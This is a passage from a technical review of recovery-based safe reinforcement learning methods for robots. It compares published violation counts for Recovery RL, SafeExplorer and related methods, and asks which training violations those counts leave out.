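Camera images seem to be part of the difficulty. The critic missed a larger share of the violations in Image Maze than in the ordinary Maze, where the agent observes its exact position. The two mazes have different walls, though, and the model-free figure for Image Maze has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The moving arm had a clearer effect. With model-based recovery, it reduced the share of violations the critic had flagged from 98% to 27%, even though the settings allowed two more steps of warning. The critic evidently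 had trouble predicting where the arm would be.

Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high shares encouraging, because a robot could call a human supervisor whenever the critic raised an alarm. The alarm would have to come early enough for the supervisor to take over. In the Maze, even a perfect critic with these settings would give only two steps' notice of a collision that was certain to happen, which is too short. The researchers count late alarms as failures of the recovery policy, so the shares don't measure how many violations a supervisor could have prevented.

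Recovery can also be expected to start late, because the critic estimates the combined risk of both policies. An accurate critic therefore allows a bad action if the recovery policy could easily undo it. The recovery policy then takes over close to the last moment it can still help, with little room for error. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) note in *MESA*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, that a critic pretrained mostly on collisions starts out too cautious and becomes less so during online training.

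A critic trained on a worse policy might leave a larger safety margin. Wang, Yuan and Ren tested this for their method, TU-Recovery, in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They compared a critic that estimated the risk of continuing with random actions with one that estimated the risk of following a trained recovery policy. The critic for random actions led to higher reward and lower cost. They attribute this to the shape of its estimates, which fell evenly in all directions with distance from an obstacle. The result also fits the idea that a critic's risk estimates should not depend too much on a skilled recovery policy, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

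### Gains over agents that ignore the constraint

The largest published gains come from comparisons with agents that have no protection. Daneshmand and colleagues report that SafeExplorer had 255 times fewer training falls than standard PPO on HalfCheetah, 43 times fewer on Ant and 21 times fewer on the simulated Go1 robot, with ten seeds each. Its final reward matched or exceeded PPO's. However, SafeExplorer starts with a working recovery controller, while PPO has to learn from its falls how to stay upright.

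The quality of that controller probably explains some of the difference between tasks. On Ant, 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah. SafeExplorer still reached the success threshold on Ant with all ten seeds, while none of the five baselines reached it with any seed.

An ablation of SafeExplorer on Ant parallels Recovery RL's relabelling result. SafeExplorer normally masks the recovery controller's actions, which excludes them from the task policy's update. Without the mask, only two of ten seeds reached the threshold. Relabelling couldn't have replaced the mask, because SafeExplorer's PPO assumes that its data comes from the policy it is updating, while Recovery RL's SAC can learn from data produced in other ways. In both methods, the task policy needed updates that correctly accounted for which policy had chosen each action, as well as a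 recovery policy that prevented accidents.

The gains for TU-Recovery were smaller. Its critic and recovery policy learn first, without information about the task, and then stay fixed while the task policy learns. Wang and colleagues compared it with unconstrained SAC on one navigation task built with Safety Gym. They also tried two versions that give the task policy a bonus for proposing actions similar to the recovery policy's when the risk is high. The training figures are averages over five runs, and the final figures over ten runs with the recovery policy switched off.

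| Method | Average reward / average cost in training | Maximum reward / maximum cost in training | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained SAC | 1.32 | 0.80 | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| TU-Recovery | 2.56 | 1.23 | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| TU-Recovery, bonus with S-shaped weighting | 2.68 | 1.05 | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| TU-Recovery, bonus with Gaussian weighting | 2.67 | 1.42 | 22.6 | 5.8 |

Recovery almost doubled the average reward per unit of cost during training. The bonus raised that ratio by only about 4% more, and one version of it lowered the ratio of the maxima. Its main benefit came after training, when it lowered the cost of the task policy acting alone by about 46% with the S-shaped weighting and 28% with the Gaussian one. Wang and colleagues introduced the bonus because the two policies could conflict near an obstacle, so that the robot moved back and forth at the edge of the recovery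 zone. The robot in Recovery RL's maze bounced in much the same way, but in TU-Recovery the problem sometimes persisted after training had converged.

### Gains over constrained methods

Wagener and colleagues compared SAILR with CPO, a Lagrangian method and a variant of it that filters risky actions. These baselines already try to respect the constraint, so they are harder to beat. In one task, a point robot earned reward for circling fast but had to stay in a strip narrower than the circle. In the other, a simulated half-cheetah had to run while keeping one part of its body between two heights. They used ten seeds for the point robot and eight for the half-cheetah.

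SAILR had far fewer violations than all three baselines on both tasks, by "orders of magnitude" on the half-cheetah. The researchers plot the counts as curves and give no table of totals. SAILR had advantages that the baselines lacked. For the point robot, its backup policy was a hand-written rule that braked to a stop, and two of its three versions used a model of the robot's physics to predict the outcome. One of these models assumed half the robot's true mass, and SAILR still did well.

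That robustness depended on a graded cost, which rose as the robot approached the boundary. When Wagener and colleagues replaced it with the usual cost of 0 or 1, only the version with an accurate physics model combined safe training with a high return. The versions with the wrong mass and with a learned risk estimate both failed. Recovery RL uses a cost of 0 or 1 throughout, so SAILR's main results rely on information that Recovery RL doesn't need.

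On the half-cheetah, one version of SAILR had no training violations. It used an accurate model to check whether the next step would break the height limit and ended the episode if so, so a count of zero is not very surprising. Its final policy was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed this check, whereas the versions that planned 16 steps ahead produced safe final policies.

*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) provides a cleaner comparison by adding recovery to existing algorithms. The method stores actions that previously got the agent out of danger, groups them by situation, and reuses the one with the highest reward when a similar danger arises. It has no separate recovery policy. Like SAILR, it needs a graded danger signal. The table shows total failures during learning, scaled so that the method with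 the most failures scores 1.

| Task | Lagrangian PPO | Lagrangian PPO with stored recoveries | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate to a goal | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.14 (Intrinsic Fear) |
| Push a box to a goal | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.10 (Intrinsic Fear) |
| Survive moving traps | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.13 (Lagrangian TRPO) |
| Push a block without toppling it | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.06 (CPO) |
| Turn a pen without dropping it | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.36 (CPO) |
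| Turn an egg without crushing it | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.27 (CPO) |

The effect of adding recovery ranged from none with the pen to about seven times fewer failures with the block. On three of the six tasks, a baseline without stored recoveries still had fewer failures. On the first two, that baseline was Intrinsic Fear, which learns to recognise states that tend to come shortly before a failure and steers exploration away from them.

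### Gains over other recovery methods

When the baseline already has a recovery policy, the reported gains shrink to roughly a factor of two at most. MESA, by Luo and colleagues, uses Recovery RL's switching rule and aims to improve the critic for a robot whose dynamics have changed, for example because a joint has lost power. It trains the critic on offline data from several versions of the robot so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The baselines included Recovery RL with only the small dataset from the new version, and Multi-Task, which pooled all the data without training specifically for adaptation.

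In tests on five simulated tasks with five seeds each, MESA had as few as half as many violations as earlier methods in the new environments, with similar task performance. Its advantage was largest on a half-cheetah and an ant with disabled joints. On the two navigation tasks, MESA was only slightly ahead of Multi-Task, probably because the change in dynamics hardly affected which behaviours were safe. CARL, a model-based baseline, performed best on one of the navigation tasks. It also had few violations on the two disabled robots, but only because it made little progress.

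Luo and colleagues also reduced the dataset from the new version of the half-cheetah. MESA still worked well with 10,000 transitions, a quarter of the original number, but performed worse with 5,000. Recovery RL had needed only 1,000 on Object Extraction, so that figure doesn't reliably predict how much data is needed for other robots, even when the critic has already been trained on data from similar ones.

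Shithil and Liu report that SEVI had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than recovery-based safe reinforcement learning in their experiments, which covered two simulated manipulation tasks and the physical USB task. This is a reduction by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.3, in the terms used for the other gains. SEVI also had the highest final task success, so it didn't reduce unsafe events by doing less of the task. Unlike the earlier methods, it also triggers recovery when too little evidence supports the critic's estimate. This addresses the kind of failure seen on Recovery RL's surgical robot, where the critic missed the danger each time a violation occurred.

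## Which violations are left out of the count?

Plots of cumulative violations start at zero when online training starts. By then, a recovery method has usually learned a good deal about danger from earlier violations that the plots omit. Some of these violations are in the offline data, and others happen while researchers train the recovery policy or try out settings.

### Offline data

In the offline data that Thananjeyan and colleagues collected for Recovery RL, the share of transitions with a violation ranged from about 2% to 17%.

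| Task | Offline transitions | Transitions with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Image Maze | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Object Extraction (Dynamic Obstacle) | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Image Obstacle Avoidance (robot) | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

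The total is 7,770 violating transitions, but the number of separate accidents may be lower. One collision could account for several transitions if the offline recording continued after contact. Online, a violation ends the episode, so a collision can produce only one violating transition.

Recovery RL and the four baselines that use a safety critic shared this data, so adding the offline violations would not change the differences between their totals, but it would change the ratios. Suppose a baseline has 99 violations online and Recovery RL has 4, a ratio of about 25 to 1. Adding the 363 violations from Object Extraction to both gives 462 and 367, or about 1.3 to 1. The smaller dataset of 1,000 transitions would contain about 18 violations, and adding those instead gives 117 and 22, or about 5 to 1. If the baseline were Reward Penalty, which used no offline data, its total would stay at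 99, while Recovery RL's would be 367 with the Object Extraction violations included.

The omission matters most on the surgical robot, where the researchers steered the instrument into physical obstacles. The robot's second experiment used another 10,000 transitions, but its forbidden zone was invisible, so entering it did no damage.

In SQRL, the agent pretrains on an easier task instead of a fixed dataset. Srinivasan and colleagues had a simulated four-legged robot practise running at 0.3 metres per second for 500,000 steps, then counted its falls while it learned to run at 0.4. It fell around 5% of the time on the harder task, about a third as often as an agent with the same pretraining but no safety critic. During pretraining, SQRL deliberately picks actions just below the risk threshold to learn where the boundary lies. The proof that the agent is safe on the harder task also assumes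 that pretraining covered every state and action it meets there. Strengthening that guarantee may therefore require more falls during pretraining, which are left out of the count.

The published costs of TU-Recovery, Wang and colleagues' method, exclude the two stages before task training, in which the safety critic and the recovery policy learn. The agent acts entirely at random in the first stage. The unconstrained baseline had neither stage, so the near-doubling of reward per unit of cost over that baseline excludes the cost TU-Recovery incurred while learning to avoid obstacles.

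Other groups have followed the same convention when rerunning these methods. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) gave Recovery RL and SQRL 40,000 steps of mixed safe and unsafe experience, which they describe as "free" and "not counted". That is twice the size of the largest dataset in the original Recovery RL experiments.

### Training the recovery controller

Daneshmand and colleagues give an unusually full count of the falls that occurred while training their recovery controllers. They trained one controller for each simulated robot before SafeExplorer began the task. Each training episode started from a random pose, often close to a fall, and the controller had to stabilise the robot. The table adds the falls from this stage to those from task training.

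| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls while training the recovery controller | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
| Falls during task training, SafeExplorer | 15.3 | 866 | 830 |
| Falls during task training, PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Reduction, task training only | 255× | 43× | 21× |
| Reduction with all controller falls included | 21.3× | 2.0× | 2.8× |
| Reduction if 40 runs share the controller | 200× | 29× | 18× |

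On Ant, more than 95% of the falls happened before the published violation curve begins. The robot fell about once every six seconds of simulated time while the controller was learning. SafeExplorer still had fewer falls than PPO on all three robots, but on Ant and Go1 the advantage shrank to a factor of two or three.

These totals count falls only up to the saved version of the controller that the researchers used. Training continued after that point, and the full totals were 199, 21,425 and 5,798 falls, which lower the reductions to 18.2, 1.7 and 2.6 times. The full totals are the better record of what happened, although someone who knew when to stop could have avoided the extra falls. The HalfCheetah figure is also less certain than the others, because an older version of the training code ended episodes early under a rule that the researchers no longer have. The 168 "falls" recorded for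 HalfCheetah may therefore not match the definition used later.

The forty in the table's last row is the number of runs in the study that used a recovery controller, but those runs repeated the same task with different seeds and methods. A laboratory that wants one walking policy may need only one successful run. Because its training reward left out the task, the controller could plausibly help the same robot learn other tasks, but the experiments trained each robot on only one.

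### Tuning runs

Researchers usually try several settings before the runs they publish, and the agent can violate constraints in every trial. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned Recovery RL's discount factor and danger threshold for each task, as well as the baselines' penalty weights. Their main curves show only the best settings, so they omit any violations under the others. The surgical robot also had its own settings, and any search for them on the hardware would have added real collisions.

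A tuning experiment by Daneshmand and colleagues shows how many falls tuning can cause. On Go1, they tried three values of one setting for each of two baselines adapted from earlier recovery methods. Multiplying the average falls at each value by the number of runs gives about 168,000 falls over 59 runs, roughly 200 times as many as in one SafeExplorer run. Most of these falls come from using nine or ten seeds per value, which a study needs but a robot's owner may not. One run per value would still have caused about 17,200 falls, three times the number needed to train the Go1 recovery controller.

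Choosing SafeExplorer's own settings also caused falls. One setting is a weight that controls how strongly the task policy imitates successful recoveries. On HalfCheetah, a weight of 0.001 led to an average of 33 falls and 0.01 led to 142, so the researchers chose the lower weight. One run at each weight would have caused about 175 falls, slightly more than training the recovery controller did.

A recovery controller can also be unusable. On another simulated robot, Walker2D, weak controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO and stopped the agent from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend a screening test, which places the robot in states from which it would otherwise fall and records how often the controller prevents the fall. Each failure in the test is another fall, but the test should cause far fewer falls than a full training run with a bad controller.

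Srinivasan and colleagues tuned SQRL's threshold and discount factor during pretraining because they considered tuning on the target task unsafe. This is sensible, but the main results exclude pretraining, so they don't count the violations that occurred during tuning.

### Are earlier violations less serious?

Researchers have good reasons to treat earlier violations differently. A person can supervise the collection of offline data, move the robot slowly and stop it after light contact. Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest using simulation or records of past accidents, such as car crashes. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that a robot may already have recorded violations from other tasks, and reusing them causes no new damage.

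These arguments are convincing for a laboratory that has such data or can collect it safely. They are harder to assess from the published experiments, because a violation signal of 0 or 1 doesn't distinguish a light touch from a hard collision. Similarly, if a recovery controller may learn in a simulator without its violations there being counted, a fair comparison should let the baseline do its early learning there too.

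The evidence for reuse is also limited. In their main experiments, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected a separate dataset for each task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested transfer to new tasks, but these were close variants of the pretraining tasks, such as running faster or turning a cube further.

Leaving earlier violations out of the count is least fair to a method that has none. Luo and Ma argue that an agent that learns about danger only from unsafe experience cannot have zero violations over all of its training. Their method, CRABS, starts with a safe policy that earns almost no reward and a description of the unsafe states. It learns to predict how the robot moves and uses those predictions to train a barrier certificate, a function that marks out a region the current policy should never leave. The agent explores within that region, which can grow as the predictions improve.

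CRABS had no violations in four runs on each of four pendulum and cart-pole tasks. It needed a safe starting policy but no examples of accidents. The tasks were small, with two to four numbers describing each state, and Luo and Ma found that sufficiently accurate predictions became harder to learn as that number grew. Their results therefore suggest only that training without violations is possible on simple problems.

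Two recent papers try to remove the need for unsafe offline data. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to help train a safe policy from datasets that contain only safe behaviour, as might happen when a human operator stops the robot before each collision. Looking five steps ahead with the model made the policy much less safe on tasks with Point and Car robots, but not on speed-limit tasks, probably because the model was more accurate on those tasks.

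*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses a learned model to generate imagined trajectories that are likely to break an unknown constraint. When the researchers checked these against the real constraint on a simulated hopping robot, 8% of the selected trajectories violated it at the first step and 72% at the last. On HalfCheetah, the share rose from 0% to 83%. Imagined violations can therefore replace some real ones, but the model still labels some safe behaviour as dangerous.

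### When does pretraining break even?

If earlier and later violations are equally bad, the comparison is simple. Let $P$ be the number of violations in pretraining and $S$ the number that the recovery method saves on each later task:

$$S=V_{\text{baseline}}-V_{\text{recovery}},\qquad n_{\text{break-even}}=\frac{P}{S}$$

The recovery method has fewer violations in total after more than $P/S$ tasks. If $S$ is zero or negative, it never does. The formula assumes that the same pretraining works for every task and saves about the same number of violations on each.

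SafeExplorer is a good example because Daneshmand and colleagues publish average fall totals for all their methods. On Ant, PPO had 37,600 falls and SafeExplorer had 866, so $S$ is 36,734. Dividing the controller's 17,723 falls by $S$ gives 0.48, so the controller breaks even during the first task. The table rounds up to whole tasks and adds the two constrained baselines.

| Baseline | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
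|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | never | 7 | 1 |
| CPO | about 100 | never | 1 |

Whether the recovery controller is worth its falls depends heavily on the baseline. On Go1, it is worth them even for a single task. On HalfCheetah, the constrained methods fell so rarely (9 times for PPO-Lagrangian and 17 for CPO) that SafeExplorer could prevent very few falls. The entry of "about 100" comes from a difference of fewer than two falls, far smaller than the variation between seeds. On Ant, CPO fell 838 times, slightly less often than SafeExplorer, but its final reward was less than half as high, so a user might still accept the controller's falls in return for a better policy.

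The assumption that all falls are equally bad is probably too strict. If a fall in pretraining does only a fraction $w$ of the damage of a later one, the break-even point becomes $wP/S$. With $w=0.1$, the break-even point against PPO-Lagrangian on Ant drops from seven tasks to one. The entries of "never" stay the same, because a method that doesn't reduce falls after pretraining can't make up for the falls during it.

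The $P$ violations in the offline data don't affect the comparison between Recovery RL and the baselines that used the same data, because they add equally to each total. Reward Penalty did not use that data, so on Object Extraction alone, Recovery RL would need up to 363 fewer online violations than Reward Penalty to match its total, or about 18 fewer with the smaller dataset.

### What a complete ledger would list

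A full account of a method's violations would have a separate line for each stage:

- offline data, with the number of separate accidents as well as violating transitions
- training of the safety critic and recovery policy, up to the end of each run and including any controllers the researchers discarded
- tuning runs for the method and its baselines, including the settings that the researchers rejected
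- online training on the task
- tests of the finished policy

Each line should record whether the violations happened in simulation or on hardware, whether a person was supervising, and which methods and tasks shared the results. Readers could then choose their own value of $w$ for each stage. A lab with a good simulator might set $w$ to zero for simulated falls, while one that must collect its data on a surgical robot would count every collision.

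## Do the gains hold when other researchers run the comparison?

Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the tasks, baselines and settings for the experiments in which Recovery RL did well. Other groups have since run versions of it alongside their own methods. In their experiments, Recovery RL usually caused fewer violations than an agent that ignores the constraint, but often more than Lagrangian methods, which it had beaten in the original paper. These groups also changed parts of the method, so a poor result isn't always evidence against the original.

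### Six tasks with shared code

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with five seeds per method on six simulated tasks:

- SpeedLimit: a four-legged ant runs along a track without going too fast or leaving it
- Stabilization: a cart balances a pole without letting it tilt or swing too far
- PathTracking: a quadrotor follows a circle without leaving a permitted area
- Safety Gym: the Point robot drives to a goal past eight hazards
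- PandaPush: a robot arm pushes a cube to a target without hitting a second cube
- SafeDriving: a car drives past a series of markers without colliding or leaving the road

All the methods share code built on TD3, a standard algorithm that ignores the constraint and also serves as a baseline. The constrained methods all use a threshold of 0.1 on every task.

Two of the baselines build the constraint into the objective. The Lagrangian method adjusts a single penalty weight for the whole task. Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) trains a network to set a weight for each state, so it can penalise cost more heavily where safety is harder to achieve. Each cell below gives the cost rate in percent for the final policy, then for all of training.

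| Task | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | FAC | TD3 (no constraint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | 15.10 / 8.25 | 27.17 / 8.01 | 1.07 / 1.85 | 95.34 / 62.56 |
| Stabilization | 0.10 / 16.63 | 0.03 / 9.05 | 0.02 / 2.07 | 12.89 / 20.01 |
| PathTracking | 6.22 / 25.08 | 5.77 / 12.18 | 6.33 / 11.92 | 48.40 / 42.22 |
| Safety Gym | 4.06 / 6.40 | 2.47 / 4.31 | 1.84 / 3.97 | 5.41 / 12.80 |
| PandaPush | 0.66 / 6.17 | 6.28 / 10.37 | 3.48 / 4.28 | 12.56 / 12.35 |
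| SafeDriving | 2.83 / 5.42 | 1.85 / 2.33 | 0.66 / 1.30 | 3.81 / 6.22 |

(In a second table, the final rates for PathTracking are half as high, perhaps because the researchers divided by a different episode length. That wouldn't change the order of the methods.)

Recovery RL had a lower cost rate than TD3 on every task, both during and after training. The reduction over training was 87% on SpeedLimit, 50% on Safety Gym, 17% on Stabilization and 13% on SafeDriving. On the last two tasks, the 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlap.

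The two optimisation-based methods usually had lower training cost rates than Recovery RL. Recovery RL's rate was 1.4 to 8 times FAC's across the six tasks. The Lagrangian method had a lower rate than Recovery RL on five of the six. The difference was negligible on SpeedLimit, but on the other four Recovery RL's rate was 1.5 to 2.3 times as high.

PandaPush is the exception. Recovery RL had a lower training cost rate there than the Lagrangian method (6.17% against 10.37%) and a higher return, although the intervals overlap for both measures. The gap in cost rate looks much larger for the final policies (0.66% against 6.28%). But the paper reports the same final figure and interval for the Lagrangian method as for another baseline, Safety Layer, so one of the two may be a copying error.

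Much of this would not be visible from final cost rates alone. On Stabilization, all three constrained methods in the table finished at 0.1% or below, but over training, Recovery RL's cost rate was nearly twice the Lagrangian method's and eight times FAC's.

Recovery RL's extra violations generally did not come with higher returns either. On Stabilization and PathTracking, the Lagrangian method had a higher return and a lower cost rate, and on Safety Gym the two returns were almost equal (12.24 for Recovery RL and 12.28 for the Lagrangian method). On SafeDriving, Recovery RL scored higher (0.78, against 0.74 for the Lagrangian method and 0.69 for FAC), so a user might have accepted some of its extra violations there.

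### Recovery RL without its offline data

These results come from a version of Recovery RL that had no offline data. In their appendices, Zhang and colleagues describe only a warm-up, during which the safety critic learns from online experience but can't yet trigger the recovery policy. *SafeRL-Kit*, an earlier paper by the same team, says more explicitly that the networks in the shared code learn "without pre-training processes".

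The rerun gave Recovery RL no offline data, which was fair to the baselines because they had none either. But Recovery RL had done much worse without pretraining in its designers' own tests. The rerun therefore shows how well recovery works when the agent has to discover the dangers during the measured run.

The warm-up itself adds violations. Its setting is 0.2, which presumably means the first fifth of training. If Recovery RL violated the constraint during that fifth at TD3's average rate, its cost rate over the rest of training on Safety Gym would have been

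$$\frac{6.40-0.2\times 12.80}{0.8}=4.8\%$$

which is close to the Lagrangian method's 4.31%. The same calculation gives 15.8% on Stabilization, 20.8% on PathTracking and 5.2% on SafeDriving, still far above the Lagrangian method's rates. This is only a rough estimate, and it favours Recovery RL by excluding its first fifth while counting all of the Lagrangian method's training. Even so, the warm-up can't explain most of the gap on those three tasks.

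Two other changes may have hurt Recovery RL. First, episodes continue after a violation, but the researchers kept the original critic equation to limit overestimation, since it caps the risk estimate at 1. The equation then gives the recovery policy little incentive to leave an unsafe state, which is the mismatch described earlier for Safety Gym. This should matter most on SpeedLimit, where a speeding agent may need several steps to slow down.

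Second, the critic looks much further ahead than in the original experiments. With the threshold at 0.1 and the discount factor at 0.99, a perfectly accurate critic would flag a certain violation up to

$$\frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln 0.99}\approx 229$$

steps away. The settings for most of the original tasks gave between two and eight steps of warning, and too large a discount factor had already made the critic less useful in the maze.

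Zhang and colleagues used one setting everywhere to find methods that work without adjustment for each task. They describe the methods as robust to the threshold, but they show a test of this only for their own method, on Stabilization. Recovery RL's weak results under a common setting are relevant to users who can't tune each task, but they are less informative about what it can do with suitable settings.

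The researchers attribute Recovery RL's results mainly to errors in the critic's risk estimates. That is plausible, and the missing offline data and the long horizon would both make such errors more likely. The researchers don't report a test that separates these causes, such as giving the critic offline data and leaving everything else unchanged.

### A race car and heavy traffic

*SafeRL-Kit* reports results on two driving tasks, again with five seeds. In the first, a simulated race car earns reward for driving along a road and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds 1.5 metres per second. In the second, a car must drive through traffic twice as dense as in the simulator's standard version. The last column below shows Exact Penalty Optimization (EPO), the team's own method at the time, which replaces the adjustable Lagrangian weight with a fixed one.

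| | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | FAC | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race car: final unsafe steps per episode | 187 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Race car: cost rate over training | 43% | 6% | 7% | 2% |
| Traffic: success rate | 78% | 74% | 68% | 73% |
| Traffic: final unsafe steps per episode | 14.2 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Traffic: cost rate over training | 5% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Recovery RL did worst against the Lagrangian method on the race car, where its cost rate over training was about seven times as high. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so the final policy was over the speed limit for more than a third of a full episode. The paper's text gives the violations as "around 10%", which doesn't match its table. Recovery RL still did better than unconstrained TD3, which was speeding on almost every step.

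This result fits the suspected problem with the critic equation. Once the car is speeding, the critic rates almost every action as equally bad, and the recovery policy may never learn to brake. The number of unsafe steps also has a very wide confidence interval, 187 ± 97, which could happen if some runs got stuck above the speed limit and others didn't. The averages alone aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

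The traffic results seem to come from the same runs as the SafeDriving results, so they shouldn't be counted as new evidence. For all four methods that appear in both papers, the success rates agree almost exactly, and dividing the unsafe steps per episode by 500 gives the final cost rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

### The original code, with offline data

Zhang and Guo tested Recovery RL under conditions closer to those it was designed for. They used its official code with both the offline and online parts enabled, and every violation ended the episode. Their four tasks use simulated robots that walk, run or hop: an ant, a half-cheetah, a hopper and a humanoid. A violation occurs when the ant or hopper falls over, or when the half-cheetah's or humanoid's head hits the ground.

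The researchers tested Recovery RL, their own method SSkP, the model-based method SMBPO by Thomas and colleagues, and CPQ, which learns its policy from recorded data before going online. The table gives reward per time step divided by the number of violations, multiplied by 1,000. Each number is the average of three runs of one million steps.

| Task | Recovery RL | SSkP | SMBPO | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
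| Ant | 13.12 | 23.54 | 28.68 | 11.80 |
| Cheetah | 146.30 | 173.72 | 147.00 | 92.25 |
| Hopper | 7.10 | 8.86 | 5.74 | 6.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

Recovery RL did reasonably well here. It scored higher than CPQ on every task, roughly matched SMBPO on Cheetah and Humanoid, and beat SMBPO on Hopper. SMBPO's high score on Ant is misleading because the method never learned a good policy there.

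SSkP scored higher than Recovery RL on all four tasks, by 79% on Ant, 25% on Hopper, 19% on Cheetah and about 1% on Humanoid. Zhang and Guo also plotted return against training steps and describe SSkP, Recovery RL and SMBPO as comparable on Cheetah, so SSkP's higher score there would have to come mostly from fewer violations. With three runs and no measure of spread in the table, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

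The type of offline data may have favoured SSkP. Zhang and Guo assume a small set of demonstrations from a human expert or a trained safe agent, and note that such data often contain very few violations. To cope with this, SSkP's risk predictor treats choices that soon led to a violation as unsafe, and all others as unlabelled rather than safe. Recovery RL's critic has no such adjustment, and its designers deliberately filled its datasets with violations.

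The comparison also has no Lagrangian baseline. The results show that Recovery RL can compete with some other methods when it has offline data, but not whether that data would let it overtake the Lagrangian method that usually beat it in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. It is therefore hard to tell how much of Recovery RL's weak performance in those experiments was due to the lack of offline data.

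### Walking robots with a ready-made controller

In July 2026, Daneshmand and colleagues compared their method, SafeExplorer, with a partial version of Recovery RL and with two constrained methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. They trained with ten seeds on three simulated walking robots, for 8 million steps on HalfCheetah and Ant and 16 million on Go1.

SafeExplorer's fixed recovery controller takes over when the robot's height and tilt are too far from its normal upright pose. The permitted distance grows during training, so the task policy gets more freedom. The task policy also learns to imitate the controller's actions in successful recoveries.

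The table gives average falls over the whole training run, and the final reward on Ant. PPO has 21 to 255 times as many falls as SafeExplorer, not counting SafeExplorer's falls while training the controller.

| Method | Falls, HalfCheetah | Falls, Ant | Falls, Go1 | Reward, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| Recovery RL, partial version | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
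| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

SafeExplorer also had a higher final reward on HalfCheetah (3,855) than the constrained methods, CPO (2,768) and PPO-Lagrangian (2,743). In a separate batch of ten runs at the same trigger setting, the partial version of Recovery RL had a reward of about 1,500 on HalfCheetah and fell 2,852 times on average, more than twice the number in the table. On Go1, SafeExplorer's reward was 5,509, while the partial version's was about 2,900 in a batch with a slightly smaller trigger distance.

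The ranking of recovery and constrained methods depends on the robot. On HalfCheetah and Ant, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian fell far less often than the partial version of Recovery RL. But on Go1, PPO-Lagrangian fell about 7 times as often as the partial version, and CPO about 21 times as often.

On Go1, the constrained methods exceeded their budget of 0.05 falls per episode. By the end of training, CPO fell in about 96% of episodes and PPO-Lagrangian in about 38%. Both also exceeded the budget on Ant, though by less. A recovery controller has a clear advantage on a robot like Go1 because it can prevent falls before the task policy has learned to avoid them.

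Daneshmand and colleagues also gave the constrained methods a denser signal, with a cost of 1 for every step outside the region where SafeExplorer's task policy may act. This might have helped, because the methods would incur a cost before a fall. On Ant, both methods met the new budget of 5 such steps per episode, but training still produced at least 11,119 falls with CPO and at least 8,384 with PPO-Lagrangian. Both totals are much higher than those in the table, so the original signal was more favourable to these methods.

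### What the partial version tests

The partial version is a port, a reimplementation of a method inside other software. Daneshmand and colleagues kept Recovery RL's relabelling rule, which stores the action the task policy proposed instead of the one the recovery policy executed. They replaced the learned safety critic with SafeExplorer's distance rule, the recovery policy with SafeExplorer's fixed controller, and SAC with PPO.

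They did this so that the methods with a recovery policy would differ only in how they handled data from recovery steps. This is sensible for testing how SafeExplorer handles such data, but relabelling loses much of its purpose without the critic.

Suppose the robot has tilted too far. The task policy proposes a step forward, but the controller makes the robot brace its legs, and the port records "step forward" with the result of bracing. In the original Recovery RL, the decision to intervene depends on both the state and the proposed action, so the task policy can learn which proposals trigger the recovery policy. In the port, the decision depends only on the robot's pose. Any other proposal in the same pose would have led to the same result, so the task policy can't learn anything useful from the recorded one.

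Switching from SAC to PPO adds another problem because PPO, unlike SAC, needs data from the policy it is updating. Daneshmand and colleagues say that relabelling is coherent in Recovery RL's original training, and that the bias they set out to correct appears only when relabelling is used with a method like PPO.

The port's 51,987 falls on Ant are therefore poor evidence against Recovery RL as a whole. They show that relabelling works badly with PPO, a pose-based trigger and an unreliable controller. The tenfold reduction on Go1 isn't evidence for the full method either, because the port used a controller that Recovery RL would have had to learn. Neither experiment tests whether a learned critic can detect danger in time, which is the part of Recovery RL that Zhang and colleagues blamed for its violations.

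### With recovery switched off

The researchers also tested the final policies without the recovery controller. Each cell gives the final reward followed by the total falls in these tests. The HalfCheetah and Ant policies come from runs with a larger trigger distance than in the main comparison, and the Go1 policies from runs with a slightly smaller one.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
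| PPO | 3,525 / 232 | 299 / 939 | 3,555 / 1,113 |
| Recovery RL, partial version | 2,341 / 216 | 83 / 972 | 1,926 / 1,593 |
| SafeExplorer | 4,585 / 52 | 3,124 / 90 | 4,821 / 912 |

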